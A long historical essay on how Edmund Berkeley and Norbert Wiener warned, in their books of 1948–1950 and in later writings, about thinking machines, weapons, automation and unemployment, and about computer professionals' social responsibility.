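# Edmund Berkeley and Norbert Wiener on the dangers of thinking machines, 1948–1950

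## The two authors, their books and what they meant by a thinking machine

Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988) was an American insurance actuary who became a writer and consultant on computers. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 1948 and 1950 they published three books that were among the first to warn the public that computing machines could do serious harm: Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949) and Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Both men expected the machines to put people out of work and to guide weapons, and feared what would happen if the wrong people controlled the machines. They disagreed about where the danger came from and who should act against it.

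Few such machines existed then. Berkeley counted four large ones, completed between 1942 and 1946. Two were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and two were at an Army laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland. One of the four, the ENIAC, did 5,000 additions a second. The Harvard machine could hold 72 numbers of 23 digits each. Apart from the gun-aiming devices and missiles of the Second World War, most of what the two men feared was still in the future.

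### Berkeley and *Giant Brains*

Berkeley studied mathematics and logic at Harvard and went into life insurance in 1930. He moved to the Prudential company in 1934 and joined the Navy in 1942. The Navy sent him to Howard Aiken's laboratory at Harvard, which had one of the first large automatic calculators, and he spent ten months there in 1945–46. According to the historian Bernadette Longo's *On the Procrustean Bed* (2013), he then returned to Prudential and spent about two-thirds of his time working out what an insurer could do with the new electronic equipment. A change of vice-presidents cut that work short, and in 1948 he left to become a consultant and writer. In 1947 he had invited seven friends to a meeting that led to the Association for Computing Machinery. He served as its first secretary until 1953, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Edmund C. Berkeley*.

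Berkeley intended *Giant Brains* for everyone. To test whether he had succeeded, he had the longer words counted. Apart from words he defines, the explanations use fewer than 1,800 different words of two or more syllables. He left out photographs because he thought a picture of panels and wires shows very little about how a machine works, and he included more than 80 drawings. The early chapters include the design of a very simple machine called Simon. Berkeley then describes the four real machines, predicts an automatic library, an automatic typist and a "weather brain", and closes with thirteen pages on how society might control machines that think.

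The publisher, John Wiley, had a second printing of *Giant Brains* out by February 1950, eight months after Berkeley signed the preface. Ralph Blasingame (1950) reviewed the book that April for the Association of College and Research Libraries, in *Giant Brains; Or, Machines That Think (Book Review)*. The IEEE Computer Society describes the book as the first carefully crafted and widely accepted popularization of computers, somewhat optimistic about what they would soon do. It also credits the book with attaching the name "brain" to computers, but Berkeley took up a metaphor that journalists were already using and gave it a definition. His own bibliography lists "Superbrain" in *Nation's Business* in 1944 and "100-Ton Brain at M.I.T." in *Scholastic* in 1946.

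### Wiener and his two books

Wiener had been at MIT since 1919. In 1940 he sent Vannevar Bush, the engineer behind MIT's calculating machines, a memorandum on how to build a fast computer. He recommended that it work with digits instead of measured quantities, use electronic tubes and binary numbers, store and erase data quickly, and run from start to finish without human intervention. Officials gave the plan low priority. Wiener later noted that these ideas had all gone into the modern machines, though he did not claim sole credit for them.

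His other war project led more directly to *Cybernetics*. A warplane flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's speed, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method extends the plane's present course in a straight line, but the pilot starts to swerve once the first shell bursts. Wiener and his partner Julian Bigelow reasoned that the pilot cannot swerve freely, because too sharp a turn causes a blackout or breaks up the plane, the controls take time to act, and people under fire tend to fall back on their training. The plane's past course therefore holds statistical information about its future course, and Wiener worked out the mathematics of the prediction with the smallest average squared error. By his account, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special equipment for curved paths, although the government used the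 principles for other purposes. But to work on the problem, he had to describe a gunner, a pilot and a machine in the same terms.

In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues named the study that grew out of this "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman. It covers "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". A Paris publisher had asked him for a book on it, and he wrote it largely in Mexico, where he was working with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The Technology Press and, as Wiener noted in a later book, John Wiley published the American edition. Wiley published Berkeley's book a year after Wiener's.

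*Cybernetics* is hard for a lay reader. Wiener says that he avoided mathematical symbols as far as possible, but the chapters on prediction and feedback are full of them. His warning about automatic factories and the people they would displace takes up about four pages at the end of the introduction. The book still found a public. A writer for the magazine Time, looking back some three years, recalled Wiener as a "longhair" who had coined a word, and now called the book a classic and Wiener a prophet to whom businessmen listened. The writer was reporting on a dinner of managers in Manhattan at which Wiener repeated his warning about unemployment. Earlier audiences had dismissed him as an alarmist, but this one did not laugh. An executive of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, nevertheless assured the diners that his firm had not built a Frankenstein's monster.

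Wiener turned the four pages into a book for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in Boston and London in 1950. The London edition has 241 pages. According to the front cover, "the 'mechanical brain' and similar machines can destroy human values" or help people to realize them as never before. The phrase "mechanical brain" was common by then, so its use on the cover is no evidence that Wiener or his publisher took it from Berkeley. Brain Pickings (2018) lists the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier among the people the book influenced.

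Quotations from Wiener should be checked against the right edition, because he revised both books. He rewrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1954, tightening its structure and cutting many details and some of his political opinions. In the 1950 text he describes the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". In the 1954 preface he gives first place to the effect on modern life of the physicist Willard Gibbs's statistical view of the world. Modern readers are likely to meet the later version, since the 1989 reprint carries copyright dates of both 1950 and 1954. The second edition of *Cybernetics*, from 1961, reprints the 1948 text with corrections and adds a preface and two chapters, one on learning and self-reproducing machines and one on brain waves. Wiener's remarks there about a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer were therefore not part of what he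 told the public in the 1940s.

### Berkeley's mechanical brain

Berkeley opens his book by asking whether a machine can think. He argues that nobody can yet observe a living brain closely enough to see how it adds 2 and 3, so we have to define thinking by the kind of behaviour we call thinking. A person who adds 12 and 8 is thinking, and the Harvard machine adds two 23-digit numbers in three-tenths of a second. A walker who reads a signpost at a fork and picks a road is thinking, and the Bell Laboratories machine can test whether a number is bigger than 3 and choose its next process accordingly. Someone who looks up 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo is also thinking, and the same machine could store the map as a list of city blocks and find the address. Berkeley concludes that a machine can think because it "can calculate, conclude, and choose".

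The argument depends on the premise that behaviour is enough to show whether something thinks. Someone who holds that thinking also requires understanding or awareness can accept all three comparisons and still reject the conclusion. The standard is also so low that an ordinary desk adding machine meets it. Berkeley accepts this, since he uses one as an example.

Berkeley reserves the term "mechanical brain" for a machine that handles information, transfers it automatically from one part to another, and has flexible control over the sequence of its operations. He says machines that handle information have existed for more than 2,000 years, but with the new ones nobody has to carry a number from one part to the next or stand by to give orders from minute to minute. An operator writes out the whole program, puts it in and presses a button. This is close to what Wiener had asked for in 1940,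 so the two men had much the same device in mind.

Berkeley also acknowledged that no mechanical brain could yet think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complex situation outside itself, though a fox can do all of these. He saw good reason to believe that machines would eventually do most of them, if not all.

### Wiener's feedback

Wiener approached the subject through control. The central idea of his book is feedback, the use of a system's own results to correct what it does next. He also compared computers with brains, since a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a binary digit is either 1 or 0. He thought the fast computer was an almost ideal model of the problems of the nervous system. In a closing note on chess, which MIT Libraries' *Year 88* quotes, he judged that a machine might play as well as most of the human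 race.

Wiener's plainest example of feedback is the household thermostat. Someone sets the temperature they want, and the device compares it with the actual temperature of the house. It increases the flow of fuel if the house is too cold and cuts the flow if the house is too warm. The change in temperature then alters the next comparison, so the house stays close to the setting without anyone watching.

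A gun can correct its aim in the same way. In *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor*, Kevin Kelly describes the heavy naval guns of the Second World War. A sailor moved a small lever, which opened a valve, and oil under pressure drove a large piston that swung the barrel. As the barrel swung, it pushed another small piston that moved the lever in return, so the barrel's position affected the control. Radar could also supply the target's position. Berkeley describes a screen with one spot for the enemy ship and another for where the gun was aiming, and equipment that brought the two together almost automatically. The gap between the spots is the error, and each correction reduces it.

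Wiener also gives the algebra. Call the command X, and suppose that the machinery multiplies whatever it receives by A. If the system subtracts λ times the output from the command, the machinery receives Y = X − λAY, and the output is

AY = X · A / (1 + λA).

If λ = 1 and the strength of the machinery, A, is 100, the output is 0.990 of the command. If a heavier load halves A to 50, the output falls only to 0.980, a drop of about one per cent. This is why engineers want feedback.

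The formula also shows how feedback fails. Real machinery responds late, and a late correction can push in the wrong direction. If λA reaches −1, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the output is unbounded. For a device that only delays its input, Wiener puts the limit on λ at 1. Above that, each late correction is bigger than the error it is meant to correct, and the swings grow. He and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether patients ever overshoot this way when reaching for something. Rosenblueth answered at once that they do, that doctors call the condition purpose tremor, and that it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Wiener took the answer as significant confirmation that voluntary movement depends on feedback. The match is striking, though one disease could hardly prove the theory.

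Berkeley also uses the thermostat, but to show how a person's wishes get into a machine. Someone decides what "warm" means and sets the dial, and in the same way a factory owner can decide what counts as the "best" production schedule and set the machine to find it. Wiener focuses on what happens after someone has set the dial, pointing out that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of the house oscillate violently even when the setting is sensible.

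They also differed on what the machine included. Berkeley's mechanical brain only handled information, and he used another term, "robot machine", for one that also acted. Wiener thought of the computer from the start as the central nervous system of an automatic plant, with thermometers and photoelectric cells for senses and motors for muscles.

### What Berkeley knew of Wiener

Berkeley and Wiener had acquaintances in common. During the war, Wiener discussed his ideas with computer builders including Aiken, whom Berkeley thanked above all others for stimulus. Samuel Caldwell of MIT suggested trying out Wiener's prediction method on Bush's calculating machine and later checked chapters of Berkeley's *Giant Brains*.

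Berkeley knew of *Cybernetics*. His bibliography of more than 250 items lists it under "The Human Brain", next to Frederick Tilney's *The Brain from Ape to Man*. He did not list it under "The Robot Machine", where he put *Frankenstein*, Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, a paper by Claude Shannon on programming a computer to play chess, and articles on the automatic factory. His name index lists Wiener only for the page of the bibliography entry, and his subject index has no entry for cybernetics or feedback.

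Berkeley listed *Cybernetics* as brain science and did not cite it in his own chapter on the dangers. The listing does not show whether he had read Wiener's four pages of warning. He may have come across them late. *Time* covered *Cybernetics* in its issue of 27 December 1948, and Berkeley signed his preface on 30 June 1949, after more than seven years of work on his own book.

There is less evidence of how Wiener responded to Berkeley. Wiener's introduction lists Aiken, John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine as the computer builders who heard his ideas, but not Berkeley. The omission means little, because Wiener dated the introduction November 1947, more than a year before *Giant Brains*. Any response would more likely be in his letters and later reviews.

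## Berkeley's case for public control of robot machines

Most of *Giant Brains* is about what machines could do for people. In chapter 11 Berkeley predicts a pocket instrument that its owner would talk to and that would store or return information. He also describes a "psychological trainer" for patients with neuroses. A physician would load it with films and a program of instructions, the patient would press buttons such as "Yes", "It depends" and "Repeat", and the machine would select what to show next. Other machines would model the whole economy and calculate how much industry must pay in wages for consumers to afford what it makes.

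Berkeley discussed the question of harm in chapter 12. He expected some readers to find the subject out of place in a scientific book and told them to skip it, though he called it his most important question. He wrote that a scientist loyal to truth has no right to ignore what discoveries may lead to, and pointed to the atomic scientists, who had already begun to accept this.

He also had a personal reason to write about danger. According to SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, a biography drawn from archive guides to his papers, he worked on a project at Prudential to identify the greatest modern hazards and concluded that nuclear war was the greatest. The company dropped the project and forbade him to continue it even in his own time, so he resigned. The story about the change of vice-presidents comes from his own entry in a 1955 report of his Harvard class. Both accounts may be true, but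 he had a motive for giving the milder one. Longo shows that he wrote in the same entry that Senator Joseph McCarthy's methods had made him speak out less freely.

### The robot machine and its two dangers

Berkeley first answers the objection that machines that only think need no control because they produce only information, which is a harmless arrangement of marks. He grants that information does good or evil only once people or other machines act on it, but he replies that people build these machines to act on the answers. A guided missile, for example, has a mechanical brain so that it can reach its target. He therefore asks how society should control robot machines, which both think and act. His argument is easier to accept for a missile than for a laboratory computer, because nobody can tell from the computer alone what its owner will do with the results.

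Berkeley then retells two stories as warnings. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student makes a powerful creature and abandons it. People attack the creature for its ugliness. It offers its maker a bargain, and when he backs out, it kills his family and friends. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a company sells artificial workers for labour or fighting to anyone who can pay. The manager promises that poverty will disappear within ten years, but the robots unite and kill everyone except one man.

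In both stories the creations decide for themselves to attack people. Berkeley doubted that robot machines would ever be dangerous of their own "free will", though he gave no argument for this. He feared "antisocial human beings" who got hold of the controls. In *R.U.R.*, the factory that sells to anybody fits this fear best.

Berkeley listed physical danger first. Weapons already existed that could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two, and scientists had used mechanical brains on problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles. Berkeley considered possible ways to escape the danger and rejected each one. People could not stop the flow of technical knowledge or go back even to the world of 1939. They could not move out of range either, since a plane flying at 300 miles an hour can reach any spot on earth in less than 48 hours. He also did not trust luck, because most species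 have died out.

The second danger was unemployment. Berkeley's first example was a vending machine for books, which held 96 copies of 15 titles. He expected some factories to become like hydroelectric plants, where one watchman is enough, and many more to cut a large proportion of their workers. He thought this technological unemployment would be the same in kind as before but probably much greater. Employees would have to ask what to do when a machine made years of skill worthless, and businessmen would have to ask who would buy their goods if half their customers lost their jobs.

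### Controls "if men were reasonable"

Berkeley first considered what controls people could arrange if they were reasonable and tolerant. He thought most kinds of robot machine could stay in private hands under public regulation, as American railroads, banks and airlines did. He wanted the Department of Defense to keep close control of guided missiles and automatic gunfire. Congress had set a precedent in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a public Atomic Energy Commission.

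He proposed an international agency for the rest of the world, perhaps an organ of the United Nations, answerable to a body representing all the world's people. The agency could identify the factories able to make missiles and robot pilots, since making them takes great manufacturing skill. It would also inspect the problems that people were solving on giant brains, because the same machines can help to design weapons of mass destruction. This second inspection, his answer to the laboratory computer, is harder to carry out, although there were very few such machines to watch in 1949. A missile factory is hard to disguise, but a general-purpose computer can work on a weapons problem and an insurance table on the same day.

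Defense Department control of missiles keeps them away from private criminals but leaves them with the organization that would fire them. It offers no protection against a government that is itself antisocial. Berkeley knew that such governments existed. A few pages later he describes how Germany, one of the most scientific countries, became one of the most prejudiced between 1933 and 1939. Only the international agency could deal with such a government.

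Berkeley saw unemployment as a problem of sharing abundance. He wanted a rule that would divide the net profits of robot machinery between the people most responsible for devising it and society as a whole. The rule would reward inventors and encourage further invention, support people who had lost their jobs to the machines, lower prices and pay for research. He thought the rule could probably be simpler than some existing tax rules, but he gave no percentages.

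To show that a vast increase in production was possible, he cited American figures. In 1939 the index of industrial production stood at 109, with 45 million people employed. In 1943 it stood at 239, with 52.5 million employed. The change in output per worker is

(239 / 52.5) ÷ (109 / 45) = 4.55 ÷ 2.42 ≈ 1.88,

a rise of about 88 per cent in four years.

The comparison is crude. The index covers industry, while the employment figures seem to cover the whole country, including farms and offices, so some of the rise comes from people moving into factories. The Depression had left plants idle in 1939, and by 1943 people were working longer hours. Factories had also switched from civilian goods to weapons, which makes the two totals hard to compare. Robot machines had almost nothing to do with the increase. Berkeley only needed to show that production can rise very fast, and the figures are good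 enough for that. They are no guide to unemployment, because the wartime government bought much of what the factories made, while in peacetime the businessman would still have to find customers.

### Three obstacles and a commission

Berkeley admitted that all this was "glaringly impractical", because most people are unreasonable most of the time. He named three obstacles. The smallest was ignorance, which he expected to decline steadily because the public wanted to learn about science and there was plenty of new information to give them.

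Prejudice worried Berkeley more, because a prejudiced person does not believe the information. He called prejudice an infectious disease. In his view, someone who lacks a thing he deeply needs, such as affection, food or opportunity, grows resentful. If he cannot express the resentment reasonably and finds false outlets, such as people to hurt or myths to believe, he breaks out in prejudices "as if they were measles". To cure him, someone must make friends with him, win his trust and help him talk out his hatreds, asking questions without criticizing, until he sees through them.

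This treatment might work for one willing patient, but Berkeley did not explain how anyone could use it on a nation, or on a head of state who has missiles. Yet he called the cure of prejudice a chief requirement for the survival of human society. He had designed his psychological trainer so that physicians could treat many more patients, but he did not suggest using it to treat prejudice.

The last obstacle was a narrow point of view. A two-year-old cares only about itself. As people grow up, their loyalty spreads to family, neighbourhood, community and nation, but for most it stops there or earlier. Robot machines are a problem for the whole world, so Berkeley wanted people to be loyal to human society as a whole. He argued that they owe it this loyalty because almost everything they have, from language to protection against smallpox, comes from countless others in many countries, nearly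 all of them dead.

Berkeley conceded that he could not easily think of any organized group with "both the strength and the vision" to solve the problem. Part of the United Nations might have some of the vision, but it lacked the power. He suggested that individuals and groups everywhere take on more social responsibility, as they do in wartime. He also proposed a public body for study, education, advice and "some measure of control", which might combine an Atomic Energy Commission, a Bacterial Defense Commission, a Mental Health Commission and a Robot Machine Commission.

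The permanent staff of Berkeley's proposed commission could supply vision by studying robot machines, but that answers only half of the difficulty. Berkeley does not explain who would create the commission, whether it would be American or international, or what it could do to a government that refused inspection. The Atomic Energy Commission is his best evidence that a strong body can be set up quickly, since Congress created it within about a year of Hiroshima. But its power stopped at the American border, and it went on to develop nuclear weapons itself. A 1961 cover of Computers and Automation, the magazine Berkeley edited, shows IBM's STRETCH, then the most powerful computer yet built. IBM had just delivered it to the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Los Alamos for nuclear and thermonuclear research.

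### The locksmith

Berkeley spent much of his later life on the other suggestion, that individuals should take responsibility. He started his magazine in 1951 and sold small robots and logic kits by mail. According to SNAC, most of this work was based on the premise that helping ordinary people to think logically would end the nuclear threat. The publisher's summary of Longo's biography, *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* (2015), adds that he expected better reasoning to lead to fewer large wars. These hopes are hard to reconcile with his view in 1949 that information does not reach prejudiced people.

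In 1958 Berkeley turned to the social responsibility of his own profession. He described this in a 1962 book, two chapters of which appear in Computers and People (1976), the later name of his magazine. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, a Mrs P. Cammer of Long Island refused a subscription because she thought computers were on the whole more of a curse than a blessing. Berkeley wrote that her letter was apparently the first ripple of concern in the field, overlooking his own 1949 chapter. The magazine then asked readers whether computer people should discuss their social responsibility. About 250 voted yes and 140 no. Some objected that computer scientists had no special competence in social questions and had only the same duties as any other scientist or citizen.

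Berkeley answered in May 1958 with a parable, written under the pen name Neil Macdonald. A stranger asks a skilled locksmith to make a key for a safe. The stranger will not say whose safe it is and insists on a blindfold, but he offers high pay and some interesting science. The locksmith accepts, reasoning that the stranger would otherwise find someone else. After several years the locksmith gets the safe open, and the stranger pays him and warns him not to talk. Weeks later the locksmith reads that the safe held a guidance mechanism for flying weapons that can find and kill any person or destroy any city. The stranger now demands that the whole world obey him.

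A locksmith has a legal duty to check that a stranger has the right to open a safe, and to check more carefully when the contents are valuable. Berkeley argued that the same duty falls on the scientists who build the warheads of nuclear missiles, the engineers who build the rocket motors, and the computer scientists who build the guidance systems. To show that the stranger in the missile case was a criminal, he cited the Nuremberg trial, where the judges had condemned aggressive war and rejected obedience to orders as a complete excuse.

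Many engineers believed that their missiles would prevent an aggressive war. Berkeley therefore offered tests for judging two countries in an arms race, such as whether one has bases surrounding the other, whether its forces are growing, and whether its economy could manage without preparing for war. These are sensible questions, but two honest engineers could answer them differently. He also said that without the computer scientist nobody could open the safe. That is true of the profession as a whole, but one engineer who refuses may lose the job to another. In 1949 Berkeley had looked to governments to keep robot machines out of the wrong hands, but he now wanted computer scientists to judge whether a government itself could be trusted with them.

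### The ACM committee

In June 1958 Berkeley asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which he had helped to found, to form a committee that would consider whether computer scientists had a special duty like the one atomic scientists had recognized. He also wanted the committee to look for useful applications, such as reducing unemployment in that year's recession.

In the letters that Longo quotes, the members agreed on little. The chairman, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, felt that the ACM had "a purely scientific function". He thought scientists should find out what computers could do, whether others used the results for good or ill. Berkeley replied that the ACM was an international society and that intercontinental missiles would not work without computer scientists. Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University favoured discussion, but he put loyalty to one's country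 before loyalty to the United Nations and regarded the ACM as an American body first.

Still, Gorn, Jacobson, Berkeley and Melvin Shader of IBM signed a joint report that December. They wrote that computer people could not rightly ignore their responsibilities or hand them to someone else, and that someone who disagrees with an employer's orders on moral grounds "must either argue the point or resign or both". They also wrote that it would be wrong to help apply computers to the extermination of millions. The report went well beyond Gorn's first position, although the committee agreed that its task did not include recommending an official ACM position.

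The report gives an example of an obviously undesirable application by quoting William Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He foresaw a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer deciding to destroy an enemy nation before any human being could check the calculation. Pickering was describing the decision to launch, although Longo takes the passage to single out missile guidance. An engineer who designed guidance systems could have fully agreed with Pickering.

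The ACM's Council tabled the report in December 1958, saying it had not had enough time to study it. In March 1959 the Council accepted the report, defeated a motion to discharge the committee and kept the committee on stand-by (Computers and Automation, 1959). Accepting the report did not commit the association to anything. One Council member, Professor Wilkes of Cambridge, England, had worried that foreign authorities might change the postal classification of ACM publications that carried such material. By May 1961 the committee had arranged two sessions at annual meetings but had presented no further report.

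Meanwhile, something close to Pickering's example had happened. On 5 October 1960 a warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported missiles coming over the horizon from Russia. At the air defence headquarters in Colorado the alarm display rose to 5, the level for a highly probable attack. The Canadian officer in charge, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, doubted the report. No other radar line showed anything strange, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The station had detected the moon. According to one account that Berkeley cites in Computers and People, the system had divided the distance to the moon by 3,000 miles and reported the remainder, 2,200 miles, as the range. This danger differs from the one in chapter 12 because it came from a machine's error, not from antisocial people controlling the machine.

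The false alarm at Thule was also a better answer to Berkeley's military critics than the one he gave them in 1961, because it showed how weapons meant to prevent a war might start one. The critics said that their work deterred attacks like Pearl Harbor. Berkeley replied that one hydrogen bomb now had six times the explosive power of all the bombs dropped in the Second World War, so attack and defence had both become suicide. He also asked what right anyone had to kill a million bystanders. Neither point addressed the critics' claim that the weapons would prevent such a war.

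### The speech of 1972

In August 1972 the ACM honoured Berkeley as its founder at a 25th anniversary dinner in Boston. Some members had asked the organizers to keep him off the program. In a speech of less than seven minutes, he told people who worked on military uses of computers to quit their jobs, and accused Honeywell by name of "atrocity engineering" for designing antipersonnel bombs used in Vietnam. Fourteen years after his own committee first met, he called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM had no committees investigating whether applications of computers were good or evil.

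Grace Hopper, who had worked with Berkeley in Aiken's laboratory during the war, walked out, and several other prominent members followed. The toastmaster proposed a toast to Berkeley, and those who were left drank it. The ACM never publicly referred to the speech, according to the IEEE Computer Society.

Berkeley was still trying to change the profession in 1976. He wrote in an editorial that a computer professional was expected to serve only his client and his profession, much like a criminal's lawyer. An "information engineer" would also answer to society, as a civil engineer answers for the safety of a bridge. Berkeley wrote that the professional would say "use a computer for", while the engineer would say "use a computer if".

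## Wiener's warning about automation, war and literal-minded machines

Wiener faced the locksmith's choice eleven years before Berkeley wrote the parable. A scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper that Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee. Wiener refused in a letter that the Atlantic Monthly published in January 1947.

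### The refusal of 1947

Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, wrote that the man requesting the paper could ask the government for it, since it was government property. He then explained why he would not help. Scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so is not always innocent. The atomic scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it. Spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home.

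Wiener also disliked military secrecy. Wartime agencies had restricted what scientists could tell each other, even on the same project, and he thought continuing this policy in peacetime would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

Wiener's claim about missiles is too strong, because missiles can also be used against bombers, which his own wartime research aimed to shoot down. He knew that his refusal would stop nobody, because the company could get the paper with enough effort. He called it a protest *pro forma* and sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide what they would do in his place. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. He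 thought critics with lower moral standards but more consistent logic than Wiener's had attacked it successfully.

The Atlantic's editor described Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists, but Fenwick thought most of them were enjoying their new prestige and higher salaries. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, gives an account closer to Fenwick's. He writes that the refusal offended or embarrassed most of Wiener's colleagues, though Albert Einstein thought Wiener's attitude exemplary.

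### Mechanical slaves

Ten months after the letter appeared, Wiener finished the introduction to *Cybernetics*, where he turned from missiles to factories. He thought engineers could build an automatic factory as soon as people were willing to put as much effort into it as they had into radar.

The machines in such a factory would be mechanical slaves. They would remove the cruelty of slavery but still undercut free workers. Labour that agrees to compete with slave labour, Wiener wrote, "accepts the conditions of slave labor, and is essentially slave labor". He called "competition" the key word. He did not know whether it would be good for people to be rid of menial work, but he was sure it could not be good to judge the machines by the money they save.

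In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener calls the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", then writes that any labour which competes with slave labour "must accept the economic conditions of slave labor". Writers often attribute this second statement to *Cybernetics*, but the 1948 sentence is harsher, since Wiener there calls the competing workers slave labour.

Wiener supported the argument by comparing automation with the first industrial revolution, which had devalued the human arm. By 1947, no American with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the second revolution to devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had partly survived the first, but the average person of mediocre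 ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

Wiener's steam shovel example shows that a machine can push the wage for one task below what a person can live on, but not that the digger can find no other work. That conclusion requires machines to take over routine judgment in most kinds of work, and Wiener did not try to show in *Cybernetics* that they would.

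Wiener's answer was a society based on human values other than buying or selling. He did not describe this society, but he expected that reaching it would take planning and struggle, at best a struggle of ideas. He therefore took his warning to the trade unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large American union federation, listened with sympathy, but neither they nor Wiener could take the matter further. They agreed with him that union officials could handle shop disputes and wages but were unprepared for questions about whether labour had a future. Most officials had gone straight from being workmen to being administrators, with no chance of a broader education.

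Wiener did not think that he and his colleagues could suppress the new techniques. If they tried, the work would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". The best they could do was explain the work to the public and limit their own research to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology.

Some people hoped that cybernetics would improve our understanding of human beings and society, and that this would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener ended the introduction by calling this "a very slight hope", partly because he believed that power always collects in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He also had a statistical reason. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to work on social problems, but good social statistics need long runs of data collected under nearly constant conditions.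 Figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, for example, do not belong in one series.

### The letter to Reuther

In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making servo-mechanisms, devices that control machinery by feedback. He refused to advise it and tried the unions again. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) told the head of the automobile workers' union that he would have recommended building a small, cheap, fast computer and connecting it to a plant's instruments and machinery. Manufacturers could mass-produce the computer and adapt it to each job by "taping", or programming, it. He warned that it would lead to factories without employees, and that under the existing industrial system the unemployment could "only be disastrous".

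Wiener offered to support Reuther, without pay, in either of two policies. The union could get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organization that served labour, or it could try to suppress the idea completely. His offer to support suppression is odd, because he had dismissed it in *Cybernetics* and warned Reuther in the same letter that other people would soon have the same ideas. The first policy was more practical, although a union would have needed a lot of capital and engineering skill to carry it out.

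If Reuther was not interested, Wiener thought he would probably have to look for a company with a liberal and honest labour policy. He knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with the machines and strong enough to keep control of them. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to labour never led to the coordinated planning he wanted.

In an unpublished 1949 essay, Wiener also warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if people combined the new machines with the value that the existing factory system placed on human beings. BeyondTHC reprints an article by John Markoff of the New York Times that discusses the essay and quotes this warning.

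### The second industrial revolution

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* Wiener explained how machines could take over routine judgment in many kinds of work. Until then, he wrote, industry had used machines mostly to replace human and animal power. The vacuum tube made it possible to replace judgment too, because it lets a weak current control a strong one. A small, low-power device can make the distinctions, and amplifiers can strengthen its signals enough to control something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill. Engineers could therefore apply one general method to many industries instead of designing each automatic mechanism separately, as they had before.

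Wiener then answered the objection that computers cost too much. The largest ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but nearly every one was a new model, and much of the price went toward design. If a manufacturer built ten or twenty computers of one model, the price might fall to tens of thousands of dollars each. A smaller computer, good enough to run a factory, might cost a few thousand. Programming it was highly skilled work, but most of that work would need to be done only once for each factory.

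Canneries, paper mills and oil refineries already used automatic controls. Wiener expected assembly lines to follow, and then offices, since a computer could take cost figures directly from the production line and do most of the clerical work. "The machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor," he wrote. He excepted the corner grocery and the corner garage, where the business was too small or the work too varied to repay the cost of automation, and he thought changing weather and crops would partly protect farm labourers.

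Wiener estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, unless there was a violent political change or a great war. He had given Reuther the same figure. He thought a war with a country like Russia would take so many men for the infantry that the government would have to replace them in the factories with machines. Radar had taken about two years to reach the battlefield, and he thought automatic factories would scarcely take longer. The automatic age would then be fully under way in less than five years. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he told managers at the Manhattan dinner that the jobs would not return with peace, because employers would keep the machines, which would be cheaper and more efficient than the soldiers they had replaced.

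Wiener predicted that unemployment from automation would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He blamed this partly on industrialists. Judging by the history of lumber and mining, he expected them to install whatever gave a quick profit and leave the public to "pick up the pieces". The resulting depression might ruin even the industries that had adopted the machines, but an individual owner could make his money and get out before the crash.

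He said he was no expert on the economics, and Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener forecast did not occur. Wiener softened the forecast in the 1954 edition, which is more hopeful than his letter to Reuther. He had since attended two big meetings with business managers and found many of them aware of the danger, so he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic".

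### The governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in Le Monde on 28 December 1948. Machines could already help predict an aircraft's course, and people were discussing machines that would choose chess moves. Dubarle asked whether a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, could do the same for whole societies. It would collect information on production, markets and average human psychology, work out what was most likely to happen, and find the best decision for the state. The state would then be the best-informed player in every game and could offer everyone else a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

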